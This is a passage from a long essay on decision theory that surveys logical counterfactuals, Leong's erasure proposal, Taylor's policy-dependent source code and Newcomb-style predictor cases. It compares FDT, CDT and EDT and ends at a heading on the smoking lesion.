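Forgetting "I maximise utility" is not enough, because an agent that still had its source code could work the fact out again. It must also forget everything else about how it chooses. The program that compares the values of *p* and acts on the best one is still a utility maximiser, but its model of itself omits this. FDT's graph likewise leaves out the function's definition. Leong sees no problem with the omission, because an agent can maximise utility without knowing that it does.

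### When the agent needs what it has forgotten

The omission is a problem if the agent faces further choices. Leong adds a second stage to a version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. After one-boxing, the agent chooses between $1,000 and $2,000, and after two-boxing, it chooses between $0 and $10,000,000.

| | From the boxes | From the later choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, then take the smaller sum | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
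| One-box, then take the larger sum | $1,000,000 | $2,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Two-box, then take the smaller sum | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Two-box, then take the larger sum | $1,000 | $10,000,000 | $10,001,000 |

An agent that knows it maximises utility can predict that it will take the larger sum, so it should two-box. If it erases everything it knows about how it decides, it can't make that prediction, and neither one-boxing nor two-boxing still has a single payoff.

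The agent could treat both later choices as equally likely and take averages. One-boxing would then be worth $1,001,500 and two-boxing $5,001,000, so the agent would two-box, which happens to be right. But if the largest prize were $1,500,000 instead of $10,000,000, the average for two-boxing would fall to $751,000, and the agent would one-box. It would then get at most $1,002,000, when it could have got $1,501,000 by two-boxing and later choosing the larger sum.

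Leong solves this by combining the decisions into one policy, which specifies what to do about the boxes and each of the two later offers. Every policy leads to one definite total, so the agent can forget that it maximises utility and still find the best policy.

One commenter asked how forgetting differs from being updateless, since UDT also compares whole policies. Leong answered that UDT must start with a decision tree and a way of telling which choices depend on each other. He was trying to explain where those dependencies come from, and he expected any solution to fit into UDT.

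Erasing facts about the agent can also go wrong when the payoffs depend on those facts. Suppose someone rewards agents that always pick the first option in alphabetical order and punishes all others. An agent that has forgotten how it chooses can't work out what it will get. Leong's first suggestion is to use erasure only for problems where the payoff depends on what the agent does or what others predict it will do, which are also the kind FDT aims to solve.

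He then relaxes this. In his example, a program outputs A or B, and its payoff depends on both its output and whether it ran for a short or a long time. The program might quickly calculate all four payoffs and then either answer at once or keep running first. It can reach whichever of the four is best, so Leong counts the problem as fair in a limited sense. The agent has to treat its running time as part of its strategy. In practice, a program that must also handle other problems or double-check its work may be unable to finish within the short time.

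### Consistency does not settle what to forget

In most of these examples, it seems obvious what the agent should erase. The Cooperation Game shows that it isn't always. Suppose that Player 2 receives both messages in the variant with changed payoffs, and so knows that she will choose A. To reopen the question, she has to forget that conclusion and one of the messages, but either message will do:

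| Message she forgets | Payoff if she chooses A | Payoff if she chooses B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 will choose A | 10 | 5 | A |
| The choices will match | 10 | 12 | B |

Both rows contain only consistent alternatives, and she gives up the same number of messages in each. So she can't decide what to do by requiring consistency or by forgetting as little as possible. Advocates of FDT would keep the match and advocates of CDT would keep Player 1's choice, and both could describe their answer as the result of erasure.

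The same difficulty arose with impossible worlds, where the agent had to decide whether to hold the past fixed or let the prediction change. Erasure removes the contradiction, so the agent can no longer derive arbitrary payoffs from it, but the agent still has to make that decision.

An exchange in the comments on Leong's post concerns this gap. The main critic is apparently Demski, since he refers to what seems to be Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* as his own post. Leong had claimed that a criterion for what to erase would solve logical counterfactuals "for free". Demski thought this was no different from saying that a theory of logical counterfactuals would solve decision theory for free. He wrote that forgetting has so many free parameters that it hardly reduces the problem, and that it isn't clear how much a criterion would accomplish.

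Leong admitted that "for free" was a slight exaggeration, since he would still have to explain why an agent should care about raw counterfactuals. He expected this to be easier than explaining why it should care about inconsistent situations. He also pointed out that deontology and virtue ethics have many free parameters too, and that one can't expect much more from such preliminary work.

The comparison with ethics is a fair reason for patience, but it also supports Demski. Player 2 cannot use erasure to decide what to do until somebody tells her which message to forget, just as nobody can tell what a deontologist will recommend until she says which duties she recognises.

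In a separate thread, a commenter asked why there should be any good way to choose what to forget, other than having a decision theorist work through each problem by hand with an outsider's view that the agent lacks. Leong said he had not spent much time on the question. He would be pleased even if the method worked only by hand, because it would expose the assumptions behind people's intuitions and give critics something specific to criticize. He also allowed that the concept of a decision might dissolve.

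### Whether the agent itself has to forget

Demski also objected that erasure seems to be a tool for decision theorists to turn trivial problems into interesting ones. He thought an agent must be able to consider an act even when it knows it won't perform it. His motto for this view was that decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent.

Leong found it odd to speak of making an outcome inconsistent if it was inconsistent all along. Only one act is consistent with a complete description of a world and an agent, and he saw no criterion for deciding which other acts count as options the agent could have chosen.

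Demski gave an example in which Omega, a reliable predictor, cooks you a dinner chosen from those it predicts you will eat. You find a pudding you dislike in front of you. Since Omega is reliable, you know that you will eat it. Demski argues that you should still be disposed to refuse, because Omega would then have cooked something else. He adds that the problem must specify what happens if there is nothing you will eat, perhaps that Omega serves nothing. Someone who says that the only right answer is the one consistent with the situation would have to recommend eating the pudding. Transparent Newcomb, in which the player can see the money before choosing, has the same structure.

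Leong can agree that you should refuse. He had already proposed describing an agent as receiving an input that represents a situation, rather than as being in that situation. A program can have a definite response to the input "you have been served pudding" even if nobody could truthfully give it that input. He suggested combining this with erasure, so that the agent forgets what is on the table and compares complete mappings from inputs to acts. The agent gets a better dinner under the mapping in which it refuses pudding.

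Demski said this was nearly his own view, but he objected to the word "input". Evidence about your own choice doesn't have to come from outside, because your own reasoning may correctly predict what you will choose. For example, Demski considers it literally true that an agent with the chicken rule would do the opposite if it found a proof of what it would do, although it never finds such a proof.

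They also discussed whether to judge a theory by its advice in situations that its followers could never be in. Demski thought philosophers fault EDT for advising against smoking in Smoking Lesion, even though the problem's statistics may be impossible in a population of EDT agents. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* calls the original problem ill-posed and tries to repair it with agents who don't know their own utility function. Demski would give EDT credit for keeping its followers out of the bad situation. Leong, more cautiously, thought that such an impossibility sometimes counts for or against a theory and sometimes just shows that the problem is badly formulated.

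These disagreements came from two conceptions of a decision problem. For Leong, the five-and-ten problem begins with a complete description of a world, including the agent, and an evaluator has to say whether the agent chose well. For Demski, it begins with a world from which the agent is missing. The decision theorist has to write an agent that knows its own code and still takes the $10, using a method that also works on other problems.

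On Demski's conception, an agent's options are the given set of outputs that its algorithm goes through, just as a robot has a fixed set of movements even if it can predict which one it will make. The problem is to explain how the algorithm identifies the consequences of the outputs it won't give. Demski added that if the description already contains an agent, a theorist can tell which acts it considered from a record of its computation.

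Leong replied that an evaluator can rightly criticise an agent for overlooking an act that it never considered, and that not every program goes through its options one by one. The program from Soares and Fallenstein that always outputs Low supports him. A record of its computation would contain no options, yet an observer can still say that High would have been best. But Leong's evaluator also needs to know what High would have led to, and a list of consistent alternatives provides this only after she has decided what to forget.

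They ended by agreeing that they were mostly interested in different stages of the work. Leong wanted to get from a complete description of a world to a problem that an outside observer can analyse, and he thought Demski was going from there to the problem as the agent sees it. If nobody studied the earlier step, he said, people would make hidden assumptions about it. Demski worried that Leong's approach took too little account of decision theorists being part of the world themselves. They never have a complete description of it, so a good theory should also work without one.

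### Leong's later doubts

In the January 2019 post, Leong held that claims about what could have been must ultimately be claims about raw counterfactuals. By September, he had withdrawn this claim. He still considered raw counterfactuals an especially useful model, but he now thought that people construct counterfactuals for various purposes and that no definition is objectively the true one. He compared the question to the puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replace every plank. Nothing in the world determines whether it is still the same ship, so people can define "same ship" in whatever way is most useful.

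One of his reasons was that an agent often can't tell in advance which alternatives are consistent. A utility maximiser that could immediately pick out the consistent act wouldn't need to examine the others. In practice, it has to assign a value to each of a list of possibly inconsistent situations.

Leong suggested treating such a situation as a data structure. Suppose a record lists the mouse as alive and the cat as both alive and dead. In classical logic, the contradiction about the cat implies that the mouse is dead, but a program that only looks up the mouse's entry will return "alive". A utility function could likewise read the consistent entries and ignore the rest. Leong admitted that he had no good explanation of why an agent should care about the best record of this kind. The method also doesn't settle the usual question of what to record about the predictor.

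One commenter compared this position with the view that probability is subjective. On that view, people may start from different probabilities, but each person's probabilities must be consistent with one another. Counterfactuals could be subjective under similar constraints. One constraint would be that when an agent supposes the act it actually performs, it should infer the outcome that actually occurs. This is sensible but weak, because it doesn't apply to acts the agent doesn't perform.

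Leong's doubts went further in *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, where he asks why agents don't use crazy counterfactuals, such as that the world would explode if they published a blog post. He answers that agents who reasoned like that would do worse. But to say this, we have to imagine such agents in various possible worlds and compare the results, and we have to choose reasonable worlds to test them in. If we considered only our own world and one with unicorns and fountains of gold, we might approve of some very strange decision theories. We could only object to that choice of worlds by saying that agents who relied on it would do badly, which is another counterfactual.

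The argument is therefore circular. An agent that starts with a set of possible worlds will usually conclude that the best decision theory is the one based on that set. Leong cites a similar suggestion by Caspar Oesterheld that there may be no neutral measure for comparing CDT with EDT, because any measure relies on a decision theory.

*The Nature of Counterfactuals* accepts this circularity. Leong thinks the alternative is to end at a claim we can't justify at all, which is no better. He compares the idea of possibility to the concepts that Kant thought people need before they can reason about experience. Unlike Kant, he expects that evidence can revise such concepts, as relativity revised ideas about space and time. He also writes that he struggled to see how to develop this view into a concrete theory of counterfactuals, and that he had almost no idea how to handle circular justification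 in general.

A commenter proposed solving this by having agents act, check their predictions and improve their models of the environment. This gives them a standard that doesn't come from their own set of possible worlds. The method works well for acts an agent tries often, but it can't directly test a prediction about an act the agent never performs.

### Whether evolution breaks the circle

Leong later offered a $1,000 prize for the best post about the idea that counterfactuals make sense only from within counterfactual reasoning. The LessWrong user tailcalled won it with *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, which argues that people made up counterfactuals but that causality is real. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and those that reason causally leave more descendants. This describes what happened, so it doesn't require anyone to imagine what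 would have happened otherwise.

The post also sketches a proof that someone who designs an AI should make it follow CDT. Take two programs that differ only in that one follows CDT in more of its decisions. That program has the higher expected utility if three assumptions hold:

- The code affects the world only through the program's outputs.
- The program has unlimited computing power.
- The designer cares only about the consequences of running the program.

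The first assumption fails if other people can read the code, for example in a public repository. The program may then face problems like Newcomb's, where tailcalled acknowledges that CDT fails. So the proof supports ordinary causal reasoning, but it doesn't apply to the problems for which people want logical counterfactuals.

The evolutionary story can explain why people reason causally, but it doesn't show that they are right to. Saying that causal reasoning *helped* those organisms to reproduce is itself a counterfactual claim, because it means that they would have left fewer descendants without it. The post concedes that this may bring back some of Leong's circularity. Leong thought both that counterfactual reasoning was an evolutionary adaptation and that people can understand it only by using it, and he saw no conflict between the two ideas.

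### Whether the knowledge account is circular

This general circle affects other accounts as well as the knowledge account. Anyone who defends impossible worlds or FDT's graph by saying that agents who use them would do better is also using a counterfactual. An account can still explain one kind of counterfactual in terms of another, and explaining logical counterfactuals using only ordinary causal ones would be a considerable achievement.

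Choosing what to forget risks a more specific circularity. Once the agent has chosen, it can find its alternatives without counterfactuals, because it only has to check which descriptions are consistent with the facts it has kept. But Leong wants it to forget facts that don't affect the outcome, and judging whether a fact affects the outcome requires a counterfactual about what would happen if the fact were different.

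If "affect" means ordinary causal influence, there is no circularity. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's program existed before the predictor examined it. You can replace the program at that earlier time and trace the effects forward to the prediction, the contents of the box and the payoff. A causal decision theorist could do the same calculation but would deny that the result is relevant to someone choosing now.

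This doesn't work for two programs that compute the same function but have no causal connection, like the calculators on opposite sides of the universe. Replacing one program gives you no causal reason to replace the other. An agent that runs one of them and really doesn't know either output can still rely on its knowledge that the outputs match. An agent that knows both outputs has to choose between forgetting them and forgetting the match. If it keeps the match because the other program's output would have been different too, it is relying on the logical counterfactual that erasure was supposed to explain.

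## Supposing a different program

An agent that knows both its code and its output can consider another choice without forgetting either by supposing that it had been running different code. Jessica Taylor calls this policy-dependent source code. She proposed it as an alternative to impossible worlds, in which enough reasoning leads to a contradiction, and to counterfactual nonrealism, which makes an agent's alternatives depend on what it doesn't know.

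### What the robot would have read

Taylor's robot reads that its source code is A and does X. Later, it runs A on the same observations and gets X again. According to Taylor, if the robot had done Y instead, it would have had different code, say B, and would have read "B" when it looked.

Three claims make the question seem to require an impossible world:

1. A returns X after those observations, and a program can't return two different outputs for the same observations.
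2. The robot reads its code correctly.
3. What the robot sees depends only on what it did earlier.

Suppose the robot did Y. It read its code before it acted, so by claim 3 it would still have read "A". By claim 2, its code would still have been A. A would therefore have returned Y, which contradicts claim 1.

Taylor rejects claim 3, which she calls linear interactive causality. It is a common assumption in models of agents that act step by step, where an action can affect later states of the world but not earlier ones. She thinks the assumption fails when an agent looks at its own code, because the code already determines how the agent will respond to what it sees, so a robot that was going to do Y would have contained different code all along.

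The robot could instead doubt that it read its code correctly. One commenter pointed out that if somebody tampered with what the robot sees, a robot running B could read "A" and do Y without contradiction. But this doesn't help a robot that can check its code reliably, and it makes the value of Y depend on who did the tampering and why.

### From acts to policies

If the code depends on how the robot would respond to reading it, then supposing a single act is not enough. Imagine that any of three programs might control the robot:

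| Program | Policy | What the robot reads | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always do X | "A" | X |
| B | Do Y after reading "A", otherwise do X | "B" | X |
| C | Always do Y | "C" | Y |

Both B and C would do Y after reading "A", but neither ever reads it, and a robot running B does X. So the supposition "I do Y after reading 'A'" doesn't determine what the robot would do or gain. The robot has to suppose a complete policy, find a program that implements it, and work out what a robot with that program would see and do.

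Taylor therefore pairs her idea with updateless decision theory. Such an agent pays in counterfactual mugging, at least when Omega tosses a coin, because it picks its policy without updating on how the coin landed. But Taylor wants the agent to use everything it can calculate, so it chooses its policy using its logical conclusions but not its observations. Demski both liked and disliked this. He knew of no successful way to treat empirical and logical uncertainty alike, short of updating on everything, but treating them so differently still felt wrong to him. He added that the agent can't simply ignore its calculations too, because it needs them to know which programs produce which behavior.

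The proposal has two advantages over the proof-based account. First, in the five-and-ten problem, a proof that the agent takes the $5 is a proof about what its actual program returns. An agent that follows Taylor's proposal believes it would have a different program if it took the $10, so the proof doesn't make every claim about taking the $10 true. Taylor concludes that the agent doesn't need the chicken rule. Second, an observer who has traced a two-boxing program to the end can still say that it chose badly, by comparing it with a program that one-boxes.

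### A different past

If the robot's code had been B, its programmers would have written B, and something would have led them to do so. Taylor accepts this. A robot that supposes it has different code should expect to learn that its programmers made different decisions, so the supposition implies a different past. The difference must ultimately come from a random event, the initial conditions of the universe, the laws of physics, or which of several robots this one is.

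This supports one-boxing, because a predictor who examined different code would have made a different forecast. It resembles Leong's proposal to replace the function f with another, f′, but Taylor emphasises what the agent would have observed about itself.

Demski suspected that Taylor had only moved the difficulty to an earlier time, since the supposed code might contradict the process by which the programmers wrote it. If they generated the code with another program, for instance, that program's output is also a mathematical fact, so the supposition has to change that program too. Taylor replied that she had not worked out the theory but had not yet found a contradiction in it. She thought it had better prospects than a theory of impossible worlds, because the latter's incoherence is a strong reason to expect that nobody will ever complete it.

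### A repeated choice between $5 and $10

Demski's main objection is that a consistent world can still be a bad guide to action. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two paths. The left path has always led to $10 and the right path to $5, and the agent has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it must imagine having a program that would go right despite all this experience.

Such a program could exist in a world where this choice almost never comes up, so that nobody designed the program to handle it. In that world, the right-hand path might very probably lead to $100. The agent would then go right, and in the actual world it would find $5.

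Demski also described how this could happen repeatedly. Imagine a series of programs that mostly go left, each with a built-in exception. The Nth program goes right if at least N turns have passed and it has gone right on at most 1/N of them. Suppose that the worlds that produce such programs vary widely, and that 10% of them offer far more money than the actual world. On average, one of the first ten programs will be in one of these richer worlds.

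Suppose it is the tenth program. Once the agent has gone left more than 90% of the time, the tenth program's exception applies, and the rich agent would go right. So the agent goes right until its share of right turns is back above 10%, and then the cycle repeats. It earns about $9.50 a turn when it could earn $10. Demski describes the agent as copying a lucky agent because doing anything else would prove that it was not the lucky one. He admitted that he was guessing how such an agent would reason, since Taylor had not specified a decision procedure.

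The agent here makes the same mistake as the EDT agent that would take the best act only if radiation had damaged it. Taylor said she expected her proposal to have much in common with EDT, because both treat "what sort of agent I am" as a consequence of the agent's policy.

### Taylor's reply

Taylor answered that every account has to imagine something strange here. If an agent that is trying to maximise some quantity U goes right, there are three possible explanations:

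- Going right maximises U.
- The agent is really maximising something other than U.
- The agent isn't a maximiser at all.

An account that keeps the program fixed and changes its output must adopt the first explanation, even though going left obviously maximises U. Taylor considers this explanation the strangest of the three. It is easy to imagine an agent with different goals, or one that doesn't pursue its goals consistently. An agent that intends to go right on its hundredth turn should therefore expect to find that its code is not that of a pure maximiser.

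She supported this by distinguishing two meanings of "the agent's utility function". The first is the agent's initial idea of what it values, which it uses to choose a policy. The second is the utility function that best describes its behavior, which can differ from the first because it depends on the policy the agent chooses. When the agent considers a policy that doesn't maximise U, it is considering a case in which U doesn't describe its behavior.

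This is a good answer to which agent would go right, but Demski was asking how much money that agent would find. Supposing that the same maximiser goes right may be logically absurd, but it lets us keep the $5 at the end of the right path. Taylor's supposition is coherent, but under it the path may lead to $100 instead. Demski said that her explanation made the approach more plausible to him, though he still expected it to fail in the repeated choice. His own side also has an unsolved problem, because anyone who keeps the program fixed needs a reason to leave the $5 in place, and no one has a general theory that provides one.

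### Changing as little of the program as possible

A commenter who had worked on programming languages for counterfactual reasoning suggested a simpler way to choose the alternative program. If the robot had done Y, its code would have been A′, which is the same as A except that it returns Y in this situation. Taylor agreed that this was one way to carry out her proposal.

The suggestion comes from Pearl's twin-network construction. A modeler makes two copies of a causal model, one for what actually happened and one for the supposition, and changes one variable in the second. Both copies share the same background facts, so she can use what she learns about the actual world to reason about the supposed one. *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel et al., 2021) extends the construction from simple causal graphs to arbitrary programs.

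One of their examples is a guessing game. A player picks a number, the computer draws a whole number from 0 to 6, and the player wins if the two differ by at most 1. She picks 1 and loses. The probability that she would have won with 4 is 3/4, because her loss rules out 0, 1 and 2, and 4 wins against three of the four remaining numbers (3, 4 and 5, but not 6). Ignoring the loss would give 3/7. The number drawn stays the same in both copies, and only her pick changes.

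The agent on the two paths can reason in the same way. It knows from long experience that the right path leads to $5. If that fact is part of the shared background, a robot running A′ would also find $5, and the agent should go left.

This result comes from the shared background, not the small size of the edit, since the programs in Demski's objection also have small built-in exceptions. He gets rich worlds because he asks what would probably have produced such a program, while the twin network involves no such inference. But the shared background also includes the programmers, who wrote A. One reply to the commenter was that if something caused the robot to have its code, then different code requires a different cause, which the suggestion doesn't specify.

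A defender could add the smallest cause that would produce the different program, such as a typing error on the day the programmers finished the code. This keeps the history consistent and doesn't change the money. But the agent is then no longer imagining the most probable world containing a different program. It has to judge which changes are small, much as the impossible-worlds approach required it to judge which worlds are close.

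### Which edit to make

A small edit can also be the wrong one. Taylor warned that a version of Troll Bridge might punish an agent that evaluates its options by inserting special cases into its code. In Demski's version, the edit helps because a program with a special instruction to cross would do so without first proving that crossing is safe. Its crossing therefore isn't evidence that arithmetic is inconsistent, and the agent can expect +10. But a different troll might blow up the bridge under anyone whose code contains such an instruction. An agent that evaluates crossing by adding the instruction would then expect an explosion and stay, even if a program that crossed after comparing the payoffs would have been safe.

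A more general difficulty is that many different programs fit the phrase "a program that does Y". *Demystifying Dependence* (Koppel and Jackson, 2020) discusses a similar problem in finding the causes of software bugs. Suppose a program tends to crash when a piece of text is longer than 1,000 characters. To test whether the length causes the crash, you have to make the text longer, but the result may depend on which longer text you choose. If the program stores the length separately, you could change just that number, but the program would then crash because the number no longer matched the text, and that crash would be no evidence about the original bug.

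Koppel and Jackson conclude that someone has to specify which changes are reasonable, and that the program's code generally doesn't contain this information. If they are right, an agent can know every line of its own code and still not know which program to suppose in its place. One commenter on Taylor's proposal was content to leave the choice of edits to the designer, and thought this would trouble mainly philosophers who want a single correct meaning for counterfactual sentences. Another argued that this freedom brings back the problem Taylor wanted to solve, since two observers who choose different replacements may disagree about whether the agent chose well. Taylor agreed that the replacement is underdetermined, and said that this makes no difference in most decision problems but remains a theoretical problem.

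Even how we force a particular value can matter. *From Programs to Causal Models* defines an intervention as an operation that turns one program into another, in which chosen variables keep chosen values throughout the run. In the paper's example, two neighbors, Bea and Cam, would each like to help Alf, but only if the other isn't already helping. When Alf gets into trouble, both look, see nobody there, and set out. If we hold "Bea is helping" fixed from the start, Cam sees her and stays home, although Bea would have gone anyway. Similarly, if a robot's program consults its provisional answer while it deliberates, fixing that answer at the start may change behavior that editing the last line would not.

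### Before or after the prediction

The timing of the edit also matters in Newcomb's problem. Let A be a one-boxing program, let A′ be the same program altered to two-box, and let the predictor be perfect at forecasting whatever program she examines:

| When A′ replaces A | Program the predictor examines | Closed box | Winnings from two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | A′ | empty | $1,000 |
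| After the forecast | A | full | $1,001,000 |

Both rows make equally small edits, and each describes a consistent world. The first row gives FDT's evaluation of two-boxing, and the second gives CDT's.

The blog post *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) uses this difference to explain the whole dispute. It treats the environment as a program that takes a policy as its input and returns a payoff, and the agent picks the policy with the highest payoff:

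Policy\* = argmax over policies of Env(Policy)

For Newcomb's problem, Env runs the policy once for the forecast and once for the choice, as the program that UDT uses does. One-boxing then gives the best result. To get CDT's answer, the post adds a line that overrides the second result while Env is running. It concludes that FDT and CDT disagree about the environment, and that two-boxing would be right if an agent really could override its program in a way the predictor had not foreseen.

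A causal decision theorist needn't accept that description, because she can use the override to isolate what the act causes without believing that an override will ever happen. The post does show that once somebody has written Env, the agent never has to suppose that a program gives an output it doesn't give. It only compares what Env returns for different inputs.

But whoever writes Env has already separated the agent from its surroundings and decided which calculations depend on its policy. Taylor made the same point about UDT, which she thinks works well for problems in this form. She meant policy-dependent source code to apply to a robot that is part of the physical world it studies, and nothing in that world marks where a different program should go.

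Tavares and colleagues designed a language in which a variable's name serves as such a mark. Replacing the definition of A changes everything that refers to A by name, directly or indirectly, but it does not change a predictor's own code that computes the same function.

### One universe or several

Taylor later lost some confidence in policy-dependent source code and moved back toward counterfactual nonrealism. She was concerned that the proposal needs a collection of deterministic universes in which the agent has different programs. If there is only one universe, with fixed laws and a fixed beginning, the agent has only its actual program.

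Taylor changed her mind after modeling the choice between $5 and $10 in linear logic, a system in which a premise can be used up. For example, a dollar can buy a candy bar or a gumball from a vending machine, but not both. In her model, the agent begins with a premise called "Start". One rule turns "Start" into $5 and a record that the agent took the $5, and another does the same for the $10. Other rules let the agent infer its program's output from that record. Before acting, the agent can use either rule, so it can compare the bills. Afterward, "Start" is gone, and the model can't show what would have happened if the agent had taken the other bill.

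The agent can't use the link between its program and its choice until it has acted, so knowing its code never rules out an option beforehand. One commenter saw little benefit in this over existing methods. Taylor replied that it avoids an endless search for proofs, handles decisions with several steps more neatly, and also works for agents that don't know their code. But she noted that the model fails if the program must answer within a limited number of steps. The agent could then run its own program to the end, learn the output, and take the other bill, which would contradict the rule that its choice always matches its program. Policy-dependent source code does allow for an agent that has learned its output in advance, because the agent can still ask how a different program would have fared.

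## Closed boxes, imperfect predictors and blackmail

An agent that is still thinking about a closed box knows neither the forecast nor its own choice, so it can compare one-boxing with two-boxing without forgetting anything or supposing that it runs a different program. On the knowledge account, for each choice it has not ruled out, the agent estimates how likely the box is to be full if it makes that choice, then averages the payoffs using those probabilities. EDT uses the same procedure, so the knowledge account might just be EDT for agents that haven't finished reasoning.

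### How accurate the predictor has to be

Suppose the agent knows that the predictor is right with probability *q*, whichever choice the agent makes. Then:

EU(one-box) = q × $1,000,000

EU(two-box) = (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000

One-boxing is better if *q* × $2,000,000 exceeds $1,001,000, that is, if *q* is greater than 0.5005. At 0.5005, each choice is worth $500,500. The predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance, because the closed box may hold a thousand times as much as the open one. The knowledge account and EDT share this threshold, since both put the chance that the closed box is full at *q* if the agent one-boxes and 1 − *q* if it two-boxes. FDT shares it too, provided the forecast depends on the agent's function.

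More generally, let *d* be the probability of a full box if the agent one-boxes, minus the probability of a full box if it two-boxes. One-boxing gains d × $1,000,000 and gives up $1,000, so it is better whenever *d* is more than 0.001. For a predictor of accuracy *q*, *d* is 2q − 1. The theories calculate *d* differently. In this problem, *d* is zero under CDT. Under EDT, it is the difference between the conditional probabilities of a full box given each choice, and under FDT it includes only differences that come from subjunctive dependence.

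A predictor can be highly accurate even when *d* is small. Suppose 99% of players one-box and the predictor fills the box for everybody. She is right 99% of the time, but *d* is zero, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, works out what the predictor has to know. The player has one system that forms beliefs and another that decides, and the first is uncertain what the second will do. It gives one-boxing a probability *p*. The predictor has the same prior beliefs and all of the player's data, and perhaps more data besides. She arrives at her own probability, ω, that the player will one-box, and fills the box with probability ω. Let σ² be the variance of ω from the player's point of view, which measures how far the player expects ω to differ from *p*. Then:

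P(full | one-box) = p + σ²/p

P(full | two-box) = p − σ²/(1 − p)

Subtracting gives *d* = σ²/(*p*(1 − *p*)). Suppose *p* is 0.5. If the player thinks ω is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, then σ² is 0.01 and *d* is 0.04, so one-boxing is better. If the player thinks ω is equally likely to be 0.49 or 0.51, *d* is only 0.0004, and two-boxing is better. If the predictor has no extra data, σ² is 0 and the player should two-box.

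A player who reasons like this one-boxes only if she thinks the predictor knows something about her decision that she doesn't. As she learns more about herself, the predictor's advantage shrinks and two-boxing looks better. If she becomes certain of her choice, she can no longer compare the two options. We would expect this if counterfactuals describe ignorance, but FDT's defenders will find it odd, because the predictor's forecast depends on her function just as much after she has studied herself as before.

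### Predictors that rely on a trait

Many ways of forecasting a choice don't involve modeling the chooser's reasoning. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and that the predictor knows only the player's nationality. Or the predictor might paint the open box green, knowing that green is the player's favorite color, and predict that the player will take it.

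Here is a case with numbers. Half of all players carry a harmless gene. Nine in ten carriers one-box, and one in ten of the others does. The predictor tests each player for the gene and fills the box for carriers only, so she is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. An agent that treats itself as a typical player and conditions on its choice gets these figures:

| What the agent knows about itself | One-box | Two-box |
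|---|---|---|
| It carries the gene | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| It doesn't carry the gene | $0 | $1,000 |
| Nothing | $900,000 | $101,000 |

EDT takes both boxes if the agent knows its test result and one box if it doesn't. This is uncomfortable, because an agent that doesn't know its result can see that learning either result would lead it to take both boxes. FDT takes both boxes in every row. The gene doesn't depend on what the agent's function returns, so an agent that hasn't seen its result gives the box a 50% chance of being full whatever it chooses, and expects $500,000 from one-boxing and $501,000 from two-boxing.

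The simplest version of the knowledge account agrees with EDT in the last row. "If I one-box, I'm probably a carrier" fits everything the agent knows. But the agent also knows that its reasoning can't alter its genes. It could keep the chance of being a carrier at 50% whether it supposes that it one-boxes or two-boxes, and then it would agree with FDT. Both methods are consistent with what the agent knows, since some carriers two-box and some non-carriers one-box.

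FDT seems to have the better answer here. Among both carriers and non-carriers, two-boxers do better than one-boxers. One-boxers are richer on average only because more of them carry the gene. If every player learned to one-box, the predictor would fill no more boxes than before, whereas she would fill nearly all of them if she simulated the players instead.

MacAskill instead concludes that FDT would two-box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, because he thinks most realistic predictors would use something like the gene. Yet the appeal of one-boxing is supposed to be a reason to accept FDT, and he doubts that this appeal ever depended on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

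Demski, commenting on the critique, shares the feeling that FDT two-boxes too often, but he isn't sure that one-boxing is right against such weak methods of prediction. He also thinks some dependence may remain. Suppose that 10% of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, and that it is part of why a Scottish player two-boxes. If she had one-boxed, those other Scots might have done so too. Demski expects that a shift of this size might not change the forecast. That depends on how the predictor uses the statistics. If the predictor goes by what most Scots do, a shift from 20% to 30% one-boxing makes no difference. But if the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who one-box, the shift makes *d* equal to 0.1, a hundred times the value needed to favour one-boxing.

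A predictor who relies on the player's past choices is harder to classify, because the player's function produced those choices. Applying FDT would require determining whether supposing a different output now also changes the function's outputs for similar past problems, which requires the missing theory of similarity.

### Whether FDT's advice changes too abruptly

MacAskill also objects that tiny differences between predictors can reverse FDT's advice. Suppose a physical process tends to make people one-box and also causes money to appear in their boxes. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. Now suppose a person examines the process, sees that it will make the player one-box, and puts the money in the box herself. MacAskill presumes that FDT's defenders would count this as a prediction and one-box. He then imagines the process gradually becoming more like a predictor.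 At some point, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two-boxing to one-boxing.

Having a person make the prediction matters less than MacAskill presumes. If she only reads it off a gene, she is like the predictor who looks at eye color, and FDT two-boxes in both cases. FDT one-boxes only if the prediction varies with the output of the player's function, whether or not anybody arrives at the prediction by thinking.

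It is less clear when a forecast does vary in this way. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares let Death find the traveler by consulting an appointment book. They argue that if the traveler considers the book reliable, he should treat its entry as depending on his decision procedure, however the entry got there. But the eye-color predictor may also have an excellent record. To distinguish the two cases, FDT's defenders have to claim that if the traveler's procedure had given a different output, the book would still have been accurate, whereas the eye-color test would not have been.

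Demski answers the charge of abruptness by noting that every theory based on expected utility changes its advice at some threshold. CDT does so too, if an agent is unsure which of two causal structures it faces and its confidence shifts slightly. This is a good reply when the value of the options changes gradually. Suppose an FDT agent assigns probability *c* to the predictor having modeled its function with 99% accuracy, and otherwise thinks the predictor looked at a gene. Then *d* is 0.98c, and the agent switches to one-boxing when *c* passes about 0.00102. Near that point, the two choices have almost the same expected payoff, so switching makes little difference.

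The reply doesn't help an agent that knows exactly how the predictor works. If only exact copies of a function vary together, one small change to the predictor could raise the advantage of one-boxing from −$1,000 to $979,000. MacAskill finds this kind of jump implausible. FDT can avoid it if subjunctive dependence comes in degrees, so that a rough model of the agent gives a smaller *d* than a precise one. On the knowledge account, the change to the predictor makes no difference until the agent learns about it. The agent must then judge what follows from the change, and it can't work out how much the forecast would vary just from knowing that a model is rough.

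### The smoking lesion

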